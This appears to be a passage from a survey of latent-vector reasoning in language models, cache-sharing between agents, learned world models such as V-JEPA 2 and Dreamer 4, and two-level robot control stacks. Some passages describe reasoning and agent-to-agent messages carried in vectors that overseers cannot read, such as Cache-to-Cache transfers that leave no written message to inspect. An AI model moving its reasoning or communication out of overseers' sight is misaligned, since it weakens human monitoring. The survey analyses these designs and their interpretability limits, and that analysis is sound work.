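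A looped model also takes more time and memory to run. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that each extra pass delays the next token, and that standard software stores separate attention data for each pass, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of passes. Some of this memory use is avoidable. Geiping and colleagues had Huginn store data for only four passes at a time, overwriting the oldest, and its score on a conversation test did not fall. The subtitle of *LoopCoder-v2* still recommends "Only Loop Once".

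Geiping and colleagues' model normally starts its loop from random numbers for each token. When they started it from the final state of the previous token instead, the model settled on its prediction one or two passes sooner, with no extra training. This change lets a chain of computation run from one token to the next without passing through text as a checkpoint, so the model's opaque serial depth would grow with every token it writes.

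### Results from 2026

Coconut's direct method, feeding the last vector straight back, works badly on larger models. Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) applied it to three Llama models in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*. The average score on four maths tests rose from 25.2 per cent with 1 billion parameters to 50.3 per cent with 3 billion, then fell to 41.5 per cent with 8 billion. They attribute the fall to feature collapse, in which the vectors become too alike to carry distinct information. A model's last layer produces a different kind of vector from the input vectors its first layer learned to read. The two smaller models use the same table for reading and scoring tokens, which keeps the two kinds fairly close, but the largest has separate tables.

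Their remedy is to build each thought z from two parts:

z = α h + (1 − α) Σ P(w) E(w)

The h is a hidden vector, as in Coconut, and the sum is an average of the input vectors of the most likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities P(w). If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.4, the sum is 0.6 of the vector for "1" plus 0.4 of the vector for "0". This keeps the thought near the region where ordinary token vectors lie. Removing the sum lowered the score by 23.5 points on the largest model but only 8.0 on the middle one, as expected if the explanation is right.

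Their method averaged 70.3 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter model, against 61.7 for the same model trained to write out its reasoning. The model still wrote much of its chain of thought in words, because training inserted a latent thought only where the model's prediction of the next token had been uncertain. This is a good result for a mixture of text and vectors, but the baseline was low. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 per cent on GSM8K with latent thoughts, while an instruction-trained version of the same Llama model scored 67.9 per cent with ordinary written reasoning in tests by Koriagin and colleagues.

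Koriagin and colleagues used reinforcement learning on stronger models. Their method replaces the full vocabulary table during reasoning with a smaller learned one, which produces a vector to feed back at each step. In the abstract, they claim gains however many attempts the model makes at a problem. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model did improve with 32 attempts, solving 86.2 per cent of problems at least once, compared with 82.4 per cent for written reasoning with the same kind of training. With one attempt, however, it solved 57.3 per cent, compared with 61.3 per cent for written reasoning. Its reasoning was also longer, averaging about 6,070 steps against 5,300.

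This experiment weakens one argument for text, that sampling tokens gives varied attempts. The researchers added random noise when forming each vector, and the attempts were more varied than with words, though each was less likely to be right. An agent that can check its work could still benefit from the added variety. For example, it could use the failing invoice test to find the one correct fix among 32 attempts. An agent that gets only one attempt, such as when sending an email, would be better off writing its reasoning in words.

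| Method | Model | Test | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut (Hao and colleagues) | GPT-2 | ProsQA | 77.5% | 97.0% |
| Coconut | GPT-2 | GSM8K | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| CODI (Shen and colleagues) | GPT-2 | GSM8K | 44.1% | 43.7% |
| CODI | 1 billion | GSM8K | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Mixed text and thoughts (Liu and colleagues) | 1 billion | four maths tests | 29.9% | 36.4% |
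| Mixed text and thoughts | 3 billion | four maths tests | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Mixed text and thoughts | 8 billion | four maths tests | 61.7% | 70.3% |
| Smaller table, RL (Koriagin and colleagues) | 1.5 billion | five maths tests, one attempt | 61.3% | 57.3% |
| Smaller table, RL | 1.5 billion | five maths tests, 32 attempts | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| Smaller table, RL | 3 billion | five maths tests, one attempt | 32.6% | 26.6% |
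| Smaller table, RL | 3 billion | five maths tests, 32 attempts | 55.3% | 60.7% |

The rows come from different tests and baselines, so only the last two columns within each row can be compared. The results show no sign that latent reasoning gains a steadily larger advantage as models grow.

Another 2026 paper, *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues), treats a written chain of thought as a path through the space of token vectors. A small extra layer is trained to predict the next step along that path, and the model takes up to 100 of these steps before it returns to words. On models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, this often led to correct answers with substantially less text, although training did not reward brevity. Training anchored the steps to written solutions, so the method, like Coconut and CODI, depends on a supply of human-readable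 reasoning.

These models are small. The 8-billion-parameter model is among the larger ones with published results on continuous thoughts. Recurrent depth may have been scaled much further, if the unconfirmed reports about GPT-6 Astra are right. Outside the companies, the evidence comes mostly from school and competition mathematics. None of these experiments had a model work for hours with tools, as a coding agent does, so they can't show whether latent reasoning would stay reliable for that long.

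### Testing whether the vectors do the reasoning

Better scores don't show that a model reasons in its vectors, because it may solve the problem some other way without using them. The Coconut paper concludes that its model does use them, to run a breadth-first search that holds several routes open at once and drops the bad ones as it goes. On a question about someone named Alex, when the model had to switch to words after one continuous thought, it spread its probability over several possible next categories, the likeliest at 0.33. After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to a category reached through a different first step from the one it had rated likeliest.

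Aswal and colleagues repeated the test with controls. One control went through the same staged training but used fixed learned tokens instead of continuous thoughts, so no vectors were fed back into the model. It showed the same apparent search. Another kept the feedback but changed the order of the training stages, and the pattern reversed. They concluded that the pattern doesn't come from the feedback mechanism that Hao and colleagues credit for it. A claim about CODI has a similar problem. Shen and colleagues had read intermediate results of the arithmetic from its vectors, but the control without feedback produced more matches to those results than CODI did.

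The team then deleted the thoughts from finished GPT-2 models and measured what happened to the answers.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed tokens, no feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, stages disturbed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

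The Coconut paper used ProsQA to demonstrate search in latent space, but Coconut hardly needed its latent thoughts on that task. It had learned a shortcut, probably working out the answer from the question during ordinary forward passes. On arithmetic, it depended heavily on its latent thoughts. The last row is odd because that model did better on arithmetic without its thoughts. A likely reason is that its training kept returning to earlier stages, so it still tended to write out its steps and did so when the thoughts were removed.

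A second experiment supports the result for arithmetic. The team ran a model on one problem, saved its latent thought vectors, and copied them into a run on a different problem. On GSM8K, copying all the vectors at once moved Coconut's and CODI's answers strongly towards those for the first problem. On ProsQA, it had no effect. The team describes latent thoughts as hidden computation whose influence varies with the task, and warns against treating words decoded from a vector as an explanation of what the model did.

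The August 2026 version of the Coconut paper keeps the search interpretation. It accepts that the variants without continuous thoughts do well on the two logic tests, and suggests that computing capacity doesn't limit a model on those tests, whereas GSM8K demands more. It also cites theoretical work by Zhu and colleagues on how a vector can encode several reasoning paths at once. That work shows the search is possible in principle, but it doesn't explain why deleting the thoughts made no difference.

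Tests of other designs suggest the same. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded the state inside Huginn's loop into words at each pass, looking for intermediate results in arithmetic problems. It found little evidence of an orderly chain but did not rule one out. Huginn scored far lower when told not to write its steps than when it wrote them, and running more passes through the loop did not make up the difference. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extended causal tests of Coconut and CODI to models of up to 4 billion parameters. According to Aswal and colleagues, it found that some thoughts matter much more than others and that some effects skip over intermediate steps.

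Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, tried to define what a vector would have to do to stand in for written reasoning. Their main condition is that replacing a written passage u with a vector T should leave the model's predictions for the text v that follows unchanged, given the input x:

P(v | x, u) = P(v | x, T)

The vector should also drop whatever the answer doesn't depend on, differ when the answers differ, and stay the same when only the wording changes. Three methods that need no training failed every condition when tested on five open models and 23 kinds of reasoning task. Three trained methods, tested on GSM8K, generally did better at standing in for the text, but none met all the conditions.

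A developer could adopt latent reasoning without meeting any of these requirements, because a model that gives better answers for the same money is worth using even if nobody knows what its vectors contain. The causal tests matter more to the claim that vectors are a richer medium for thought than language. So far they show that small models use latent thoughts for some arithmetic, but they give little evidence that those thoughts hold many lines of reasoning at once.

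### Messages in vectors

Agents could also use vectors to communicate with each other. When a model processes text, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token in each layer, so that later tokens can attend to earlier ones. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a way to pass this key-value cache from one language model to another. A learned component converts the first model's cache into a form the second can use and merges it with the second's own cache. If the agent fixing the invoice passed its work to a second agent this way, the second would receive the first's processed reading of the code, and the programmer would have no written message to inspect. The paper reports better accuracy and efficiency than exchanging text across a range of tasks and pairs of models. The method needs a converter trained for the models involved, so it is easier to use for a company that runs many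 copies of its own models than for one whose agents deal with other companies' agents.

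## The case that agents will plan with learned world models

A language model that reasons in vectors has still learned nearly everything it knows from text. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that such models cannot reach human-level intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he explained at the RAISE summit in July 2026 why he considers large language models a dead end. He left Meta to build world models at a start-up, AMI Labs, which aims to build agents that use them to plan in latent space.

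### Why LeCun looks beyond text

In a September 2026 lecture at Sciences Po in Paris, LeCun again argued that language models have very limited abilities and are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called for a slowdown in case companies lose control of their most advanced systems. LeCun doubts that language models could endanger humanity.

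Part of LeCun's argument is about how machines can learn from video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, but camera data is continuous and noisy, and much of it is unpredictable. AMI Labs accepts that generative models have been "astonishingly successful" with language, but says they do not work well on real-world data. If a cup falls off a table, a model can predict that it will hit the floor but not where each fragment will land. A model trained to predict every pixel has to produce the fragments anyway. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a representation of what will happen, and that representation can leave out the fragments.

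Language models never had to predict pixels, so the difficulty of doing so is not evidence against them. The case against them depends on a separate claim, which the company presents as a shared belief, not a finding: "real intelligence does not start in language. It starts in the world."

AMI Labs also says that agents planning this way would be subject to safety guardrails. A planner that predicts the result of each action before taking it could reject any action whose predicted result is forbidden. That would work only if the model's representation kept the information needed to recognize a forbidden result, and JEPA models are designed to discard detail.

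The company has published research but has not released a product. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, a Saudi newspaper article relaying a TechCrunch report, says that co-founder Michael Rabbat described the company as still researching and building, and gave no product plans or dates. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) singles out *H-JEPA*, an October 2026 paper, because all five authors list the company as an affiliation, whereas earlier papers by the company's researchers mostly had ties to previous employers such as Meta. The journal also credits the company with *RoboJEPA*, from the same month, but that paper came from Meta's research lab, FAIR.

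### Three kinds of world model

People use the term "world model" for at least three designs, which produce different things and help an agent in different ways.

| Example | What the model produces | How an agent uses it | Where text enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (Meta) | vectors that represent the next state | compares possible actions before each move | nowhere in the robot tests; the goal is an image |
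| Genie 3 (Google DeepMind) | video that responds to the user's controls | trains or takes tests inside it | a written prompt creates the world |
| Dreamer 4 (Google DeepMind) | compressed video frames | learns, by trial and error in imagined play, how to act | nowhere yet; a code identifies the task |

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained their model on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and had the model predict vectors for the missing parts:

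loss = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with patches removed and y is the complete clip. The encoder E turns video into vectors, and the predictor P fills in the positions marked by Δ. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and target vectors. If the encoder gave every clip the same vector, prediction would be perfect but useless. To prevent this, the team took the targets from Ē, a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and stopped the training signal from passing through it. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the approach as a move from generative to predictive learning, in which the model learns what is predictable and relevant without reconstructing every detail.

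Genie 3 does generate the detail. It turns a written prompt into a scene that a user can move around in at 24 frames per second (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). The scene stays largely consistent for a few minutes, and the model's visual memory goes back as far as a minute. Users can type further prompts to change the weather or add a character. Google DeepMind mainly wants such models as training grounds where agents can practise in an unlimited variety of settings. Genie 3 generates the results of an agent's actions, but it has no information about the agent's goal and does not choose the actions. The range of actions an agent can take is still narrow.

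In the Dreamer design, the agent learns a policy inside a world model instead of the real environment. The policy is a network that goes straight from what the agent sees to its next action, so after training it acts without predicting and comparing outcomes. Dreamer 4 therefore does not plan in latent space as this debate uses the term, although its policy takes the world model's vectors as input.

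### How V-JEPA 2-AC chooses a move

V-JEPA 2 learned from videos without records of actions, so it could not predict the effects of a robot's movements. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on top of it, using less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people had operated remotely. The recordings included failures and had no task descriptions or rewards. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the next frame's vectors from the current frame's vectors, the position of the robot's hand and an action. Each action is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for the gripper.

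To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The robot then repeats the following steps.

1. The encoder turns the current camera frame into vectors z and the goal photograph into vectors z_g. Each set contains 16 × 16 × 1,408 = 360,448 numbers.
2. The planner samples several hundred candidate actions, or sequences of actions, at random.
3. For each candidate, the predictor calculates the vectors it expects the camera frame to have afterwards.
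4. The planner measures how far each prediction is from the goal. It keeps the closest candidates, samples new ones around them and goes through several rounds of this before settling on their average.
5. The arm carries out the first action, the camera takes a new frame, and the process starts again.

For a sequence of T actions from hand position s, the planner looks for the one that minimises

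distance(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Suppose the vectors had only three numbers, the goal were (0.8, 0.9, 0.4) and the planner were considering three moves.

| Candidate action | Predicted state | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm right | (0.6, 0.8, 0.3) | 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| 5 cm left | (0.0, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 + 0.0 + 0.3 = 1.1 |
| 5 cm down | (0.3, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.3 |

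Moving right comes closest, so the planner would sample the next round of candidates around it, perhaps including 7 cm right or 5 cm right and slightly forward. After the arm moves, the new frame might encode as (0.55, 0.85, 0.3), slightly different from the prediction. The planner plans the next move from this new frame, so the error does not carry over.

This process uses no text. A person could look up the three distances and see that moving right scored best, but couldn't tell from them why the model predicted that move would bring the scene closer to the photograph. Researchers can train a separate decoder to turn predicted vectors into rough pictures, which gives them some idea of what a planner predicts will happen.

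Looking further ahead is harder because prediction errors build up when the model predicts from its own predictions, and because the number of possible plans multiplies with each added move. With ten options per move, there are ten one-move plans but 100,000 five-move plans.

### Results on real robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two labs that were not in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model pre-trained on more than a million robot recordings. They trained Octo further on the full set of arm recordings and directed it with goal images. Each model attempted each task ten times in each lab. The table gives the average success rates.

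| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Planning clearly beat imitation in this experiment, although with 20 attempts per task the smaller differences mean little. Octo dates from 2024, so the result is weaker evidence of how planners would compare with newer robot models.

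The team also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC also considered ten times as many candidates in each round, so it was about 150 times as fast per candidate. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) understates this difference by describing a 15-fold speed advantage for latent planning under comparable conditions. A pick-and-place attempt took up to 18 moves, which comes to about five minutes of planning with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 with Cosmos. This supports LeCun's view that generating every detail is a poor way to plan, at least on the single graphics card that the team used for both models.

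The robot had help with the longer tasks. For pick-and-place, the team broke the task into steps by supplying three photographs, which showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in position. The planner moved on to the next photograph after a fixed number of moves. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well in all the experiments.

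### Planning at several levels

Two October 2026 papers reduced the need for this help in different ways. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several world models. Each level predicts further ahead than the one below, in its own, more abstract latent space. The top level plans coarse steps towards the final goal, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the level below. The bottom level plans the actual movements.

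One of their tests was AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. A planner with one level reached the goal 18 per cent of the time. A planner with three levels succeeded 73 per cent of the time and used less computing power, but adding a fourth level lowered the success rate to 63 per cent. Part of the improvement came from how each level measures distance. At the lowest level of the three-level model, most places far from the goal looked about equally distant, which gives a planner little to guide it. At the higher levels, the distance rose smoothly along the corridors. When the one-level planner used the second level's distance measure, with nothing else changed, its success rate rose to 31 per cent. A rival hierarchy that used the same latent space at every level succeeded only about half as often as the three-level version.

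The extra levels did not always help. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, using three levels worked badly, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training examples.

Real robot video caused a more basic problem. When trained only to predict, the model learned to represent the background and ignore the robot, and it scored zero on planning. The background stays the same throughout a clip, so it is easy to predict, while the arm's movements can be predicted only from its actions. The team fixed this by also training the model to infer the action between two consecutive states. The failure matters for LeCun's argument because a model that discards whatever is hard to predict can lose the most important thing in the scene.

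With the fix, the two-level model's plans followed an expert's recorded movements more closely than a single-level model's did. Zhang and colleagues did not run these plans on a physical robot but name that as a next step.

Planning at several levels also takes a lot of computation. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a standard H-JEPA planner starts with 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and adjusts them over 30 to 90 rounds. *WARP-JEPA* proposes replacing those rounds with a single pass that produces several plans, from which the system picks the best. This would make the planner more like a trained policy that uses a world model to check its plans.

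### Scaling up the predictor

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept a single level but made the predictor much larger. They trained models of between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video covering 12 types of robot, of which 6,692 hours came with recorded actions. They found that prediction error followed a curve:

L(C) = A·C^(α − γ ln C) + E

C is the amount of computation used in training, E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and A, α and γ are constants fitted to the data. Language-model developers have used curves like this to estimate how well a larger model will perform before training it.

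Models with lower prediction error planned better. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10²² operations could complete object-handling tasks that required some planning ahead. On a real arm, larger models were more successful at grasping, lifting and pick-and-place. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while those with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed. All the models planned towards a single photograph of the final result, without being given intermediate steps.

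The curve may not hold for other designs. Every model in the study used the same frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1. The team had switched to it after finding that models built on V-JEPA 2's encoder did not improve predictably with scale.

### Learning inside imagined play

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave their agent, Dreamer 4, the goal of finding a diamond in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find one, or roughly 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Training used only 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, and the agent could not practise in the real game.

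Training had three stages. First, the world model learned to predict the next frames from earlier frames and actions. The team then added a policy that learned to copy the contractors and a reward model that learned to recognise when a player had completed a task. Finally, the policy played inside the world model. The reward model scored each imagined game, and the policy became more likely to take actions that did better than expected. Each step of delay multiplied a reward's value by 0.997, so at 20 steps a second, a reward 20 seconds away counted for about 30 per cent of its full value.

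Over 1,000 hour-long games of Minecraft, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. An agent the team built from Google's Gemma 3, a language model that also processes images, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. An earlier OpenAI agent, trained on about 100 times as much data, made sticks in 53 per cent of games and mostly got no further.

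The comparison with Gemma provides some direct evidence for LeCun's position. When the team trained both models only to copy the contractors, with no imagined play, the world model still did better, although Gemma's developers had used far more data and computation. But the world model had learned from Minecraft while Gemma's training was general, so the result may show only that watching a game is good preparation for playing it.

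Dreamer 4 also followed a fixed sequence of prompts through the intermediate tasks in each game, rather than working out for itself how to get a diamond. A person playing inside its world model could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change when they shouldn't.

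Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2-AC both needed few recordings of actions. When Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on all the video but only 100 hours of recorded actions, it achieved most of the accuracy of the version trained with all the recorded actions. If this holds for everyday video, developers could train world models on the enormous amount of footage without action records, giving these models something like the supply of data that language models get from the web.

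### Compared with language-model agents

Latent planners have so far handled short physical tasks, such as moving a cup or crossing a simulated maze, while language-model agents lead on software, research and computer use. None of these teams tested its planner on the long jobs that coding agents handle, so the experiments do not show how well latent planning would work there.

A separate world model may also add little in software. An agent can run the test to find out quickly and exactly whether an edit fixes the invoice program. A prediction would be less reliable, and the agent can undo an edit that fails. World models are more useful where trying things out is slow or dangerous. Hafner and colleagues make this argument for robots, since letting a half-trained robot practise in the real world is often unsafe. The argument also applies to some office work, where an agent can't take back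 a payment or a sent email and would benefit from predicting the consequences first.

A language model can already make some of those predictions in words. It was trained on many examples of commands followed by their output, and it can often predict what a command will do before running it. By the definition used in this debate, that makes it a kind of world model that represents states and actions as text. LeCun's reasons for predicting in a more abstract space are much weaker for software, where a program's state is already largely text.

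LeCun's side replies that success with software is narrow and that general ability needs grounding in the physical world. AMI Labs is aiming at industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare, where an agent has to deal with things that nobody has written down. V-JEPA 2 provides some support for this view with its results on a test of predicting a person's next action in a kitchen. Its largest version, with about a billion parameters, included the right action in its top five guesses 39.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.6 per cent for the best earlier system, which used a language model and had 8 billion parameters. However, the test looks only one second ahead, and V-JEPA 2 became less accurate over longer intervals.

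Even if general ability does need this grounding, language models might be able to acquire it. Assran and colleagues also connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combination set records for models of its size on several video question-answering tests. A developer could therefore add physical understanding to a language-model agent without replacing the language model. For LeCun to be right about the most capable agents, planning in latent space would have to outperform such combinations, including on work that people now do at a computer.

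### Goals as pictures, goals as words

As tested, V-JEPA 2-AC has no text interface and takes its goal as a picture. This is awkward, partly because someone has to photograph or create the desired result before the robot has achieved it. A picture also specifies too much. A photograph of a robot at the end of a maze shows the position of its legs as well as its location, and only the location matters. Zhang and colleagues found that the higher levels of their model kept the location and lost most of the leg position, so the planner could aim for the right place without copying the pose. But a photograph of a cup on a shelf can't show that the robot should leave the other cups alone or stop if somebody reaches in, which is partly why robots are easier to steer with text.

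The people building these systems mostly want to add language. Assran and colleagues say words may be a more natural way to give goals to robots outside the lab, and suggest connecting their world model to a language model. Zhang and colleagues propose linking the upper levels of their hierarchy to language so that people can state goals in words. Hafner and colleagues used a code for each task but say text would have been easy to use, and list language understanding among their next steps.

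Google DeepMind's work already combines language with learned world models. Genie 3 builds its worlds from written prompts, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested them with a version of SIMA, an agent for 3D virtual worlds that receives instructions and sends navigation commands. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version built on the company's Gemini language model. In that arrangement, the world model provides a place to practise and a language model chooses the actions.

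## The case for a mix: language on top, latent or continuous control below

Most teams that build general-purpose robots already have them take goals in words, and often plan in words too, while another part of the system turns each step into continuous movement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) calls this combination of low-level control and high-level reasoning "the critical path" to capable agents in the physical world. The main reason to divide the work is speed. A robot may need a new movement command every few milliseconds, but a language model can take seconds to write out its reasoning.

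### How words become movement

A vision-language-action model starts from a backbone, usually a language model that developers have also trained on images. The backbone turns the camera images and the written instruction into vectors and processes them together, so it can connect the words "red cup" to the part of the image that shows the cup. Developers then train the model on recordings of people operating robots, each paired with an instruction, until it reproduces the recorded movements.

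Google's RT-2, from 2023, and OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, output movements as tokens. They divide the range of each number in an action into 256 intervals, each with its own token. If the hand can move up to 5 cm either way in one step, an interval is about 0.4 mm wide. An arm with a gripper needs seven numbers per action, and therefore seven forward passes, which is slow but workable. According to Figure's company announcement *Helix*, its humanoid robot needs 35 numbers set 200 times a second, so a model that used one token for each would have to generate 7,000 tokens a second.

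π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, avoids this with flow matching. A smaller network, the action expert, reads the backbone's vectors and produces a whole chunk of movement at once. Bai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning VLA*, train a similar module. They take a recorded action a, mix it with random noise ε, and train the expert v to predict the direction from the noise to the action:

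a_τ = (1 − τ) ε + τ a

loss = ‖v(a_τ, τ, h) − (a − ε)‖²

Here τ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise remains, and h stands for the backbone's vectors. To act, the expert starts from random numbers and follows its own predictions for K small steps:

a ← a + v / K

Suppose the right sideways movement is 3 cm and the random starting value is 8. The value needs to change by −5, so with ten steps the expert changes it by −0.5 each time and arrives at 3. It does this for every number in the chunk at once.

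A new action expert starts with random weights, and the training signal it sends back can disrupt what the backbone has already learned. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a remedy in which the backbone learns to predict actions as tokens, which trains it quickly and stably, while the expert learns to produce continuous actions without sending any signal back. After training, the expert's output controls the robot.

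### Two networks at two speeds

Helix separates thinking from movement more sharply. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters runs seven to nine times a second and compresses the scene and the instruction into a single vector. A policy with 80 million parameters takes that vector and fresh camera images as input and issues motor commands 200 times a second. Each vector therefore guides 22 to 29 motor commands, and the policy can react to new images between vectors.

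Figure trained the two networks together, passing the training signal from the small one back through the vector into the large one. The vector came to encode whatever improved the movements, and nobody chose what its numbers mean. The company reports that its robots picked up thousands of objects not seen in training, but the announcement includes no success rates. NVIDIA's GR00T models are divided similarly, but the vision-language model passes on a set of vectors instead of one.

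In Google's design, the two levels communicate in sentences. The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, can search the web and talk to the user. If asked to pack a suitcase for London, it might check the weather forecast and send the action model the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, works out the movements needed to carry out the instruction. The planner watches the result and decides when to send the next one.

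People can't read a planner's instructions when it sends them as a vector. When someone asked Figure's robot to pick up the "desert item", it chose a toy cactus. The large network interpreted the phrase and passed the result on as numbers. A planner that communicates in sentences would have to write something like "pick up the toy cactus", which a person could read and object to before the arm moved.

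Google's team also measured how much the planner's sentences matter. They gave robots eight long tasks, such as packing a suitcase or restoring a desk to an earlier arrangement, and paired the same action model with either Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, or the specialised planner.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Specialised planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
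| Ended a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model could not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Changing the planner while keeping the same network to move the arm halved the failures. The specialised planner and the action model together also did better than the action model alone, often scoring close to 80 per cent on a measure of progress through the task, compared with at most 44 per cent. The reason for this second difference is less clear, because the action model is also smaller than the planner.

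Sentences also let a developer replace the planner without retraining the part that moves, or use the same planner with another machine. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes the July 2026 planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, directing a Boston Dynamics Spot robot to fetch a snack. However, *Fast-in-Slow*, a 2025 paper on two-speed robot models, points out that a separate fast network cannot draw fully on what the large model learned from the internet. Passing instructions as sentences makes this worse, because a sentence conveys even less of that knowledge than a vector.

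Google has kept the division in its later models. ER 2 can plan the next step while the robot carries out the current one, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, so the robot no longer has to pause for planning in words. The movements are often the weaker part. In Google's tests of Gemini Robotics 2, the humanoid Apollo succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in. By November 2026, a reasoning model and an action model from version 2.5 were running Apollo robots on live production lines at two Mercedes-Benz factories. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) gives a success rate of 96 per cent for sorting loose parts into trays, a repetitive job in a controlled setting.

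### Reasoning in words, pictures or vectors

The action model below a language planner can also reason in words, but doesn't have to. With thinking switched on, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 writes short steps before it moves, some as detailed as "move the gripper to the left". In one run, a water bottle slipped from a humanoid's right hand and landed near its left, and the next written thought was to pick it up with the left hand. The team reports a sizeable gain on tasks with several steps. They attribute it to dividing the work into two easier jobs. The first is turning a complex request into simple instructions, which a language model does well, and the second is turning those instructions into movement.

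Writing out reasoning slows a robot's decisions. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of earlier robot models that made only 0.3 to 0.5 decisions a second when they wrote out their reasoning, against 3 to 4 for the same design without it. In the models Lu, You and colleagues trained for two of their benchmarks, writing took 53 to 70 per cent of the time per decision.

Some teams have therefore replaced the words with images. The model predicts what the scene should look like next, usually as image tokens, and then chooses movements that lead there. Bai and colleagues go further and put both the verbal and the visual reasoning into vectors, replacing the written reasoning in stages, as Coconut does. Their model, LaRA-VLA, also predicts the vectors of the next camera frame. The table gives success rates that they collected on two simulated tests. In LIBERO, an arm moves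 household objects. SimplerEnv checks whether models trained on real robots work in simulated copies of the real scenes.

| Model | Reasoning before acting | LIBERO | SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | none | 76.5% | 1.0% |
| π0 | none | 94.2% | 53.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (an improved OpenVLA) | none | 97.1% | 41.8% |
| ThinkAct | text | 84.4% | 43.8% |
| UD-VLA | image tokens | 92.7% | 62.5% |
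| LaRA-VLA | vectors | 97.9% | 68.8% |

The best models score almost the same on LIBERO, and a model with no explicit reasoning comes within a point of the top. The models differ much more in speed. LaRA-VLA took 135 milliseconds per decision, compared with 4,434 for ECoT, an early model that reasons in text, and 7,513 for ThinkAct. ECoT and ThinkAct each have 7 billion parameters and LaRA-VLA has 4 billion, so not all of the difference comes from dropping text reasoning.

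Bai and colleagues also compared versions of their own model on SimplerEnv, giving each version 24 attempts at each of four tasks. The model succeeded in 53 of 96 attempts (55.2 per cent) without reasoning, 56 (58.3 per cent) with written reasoning, and 66 (68.8 per cent) with verbal and visual reasoning in vectors. The ten-success lead of vectors over text is promising, but chance could account for a good part of it.

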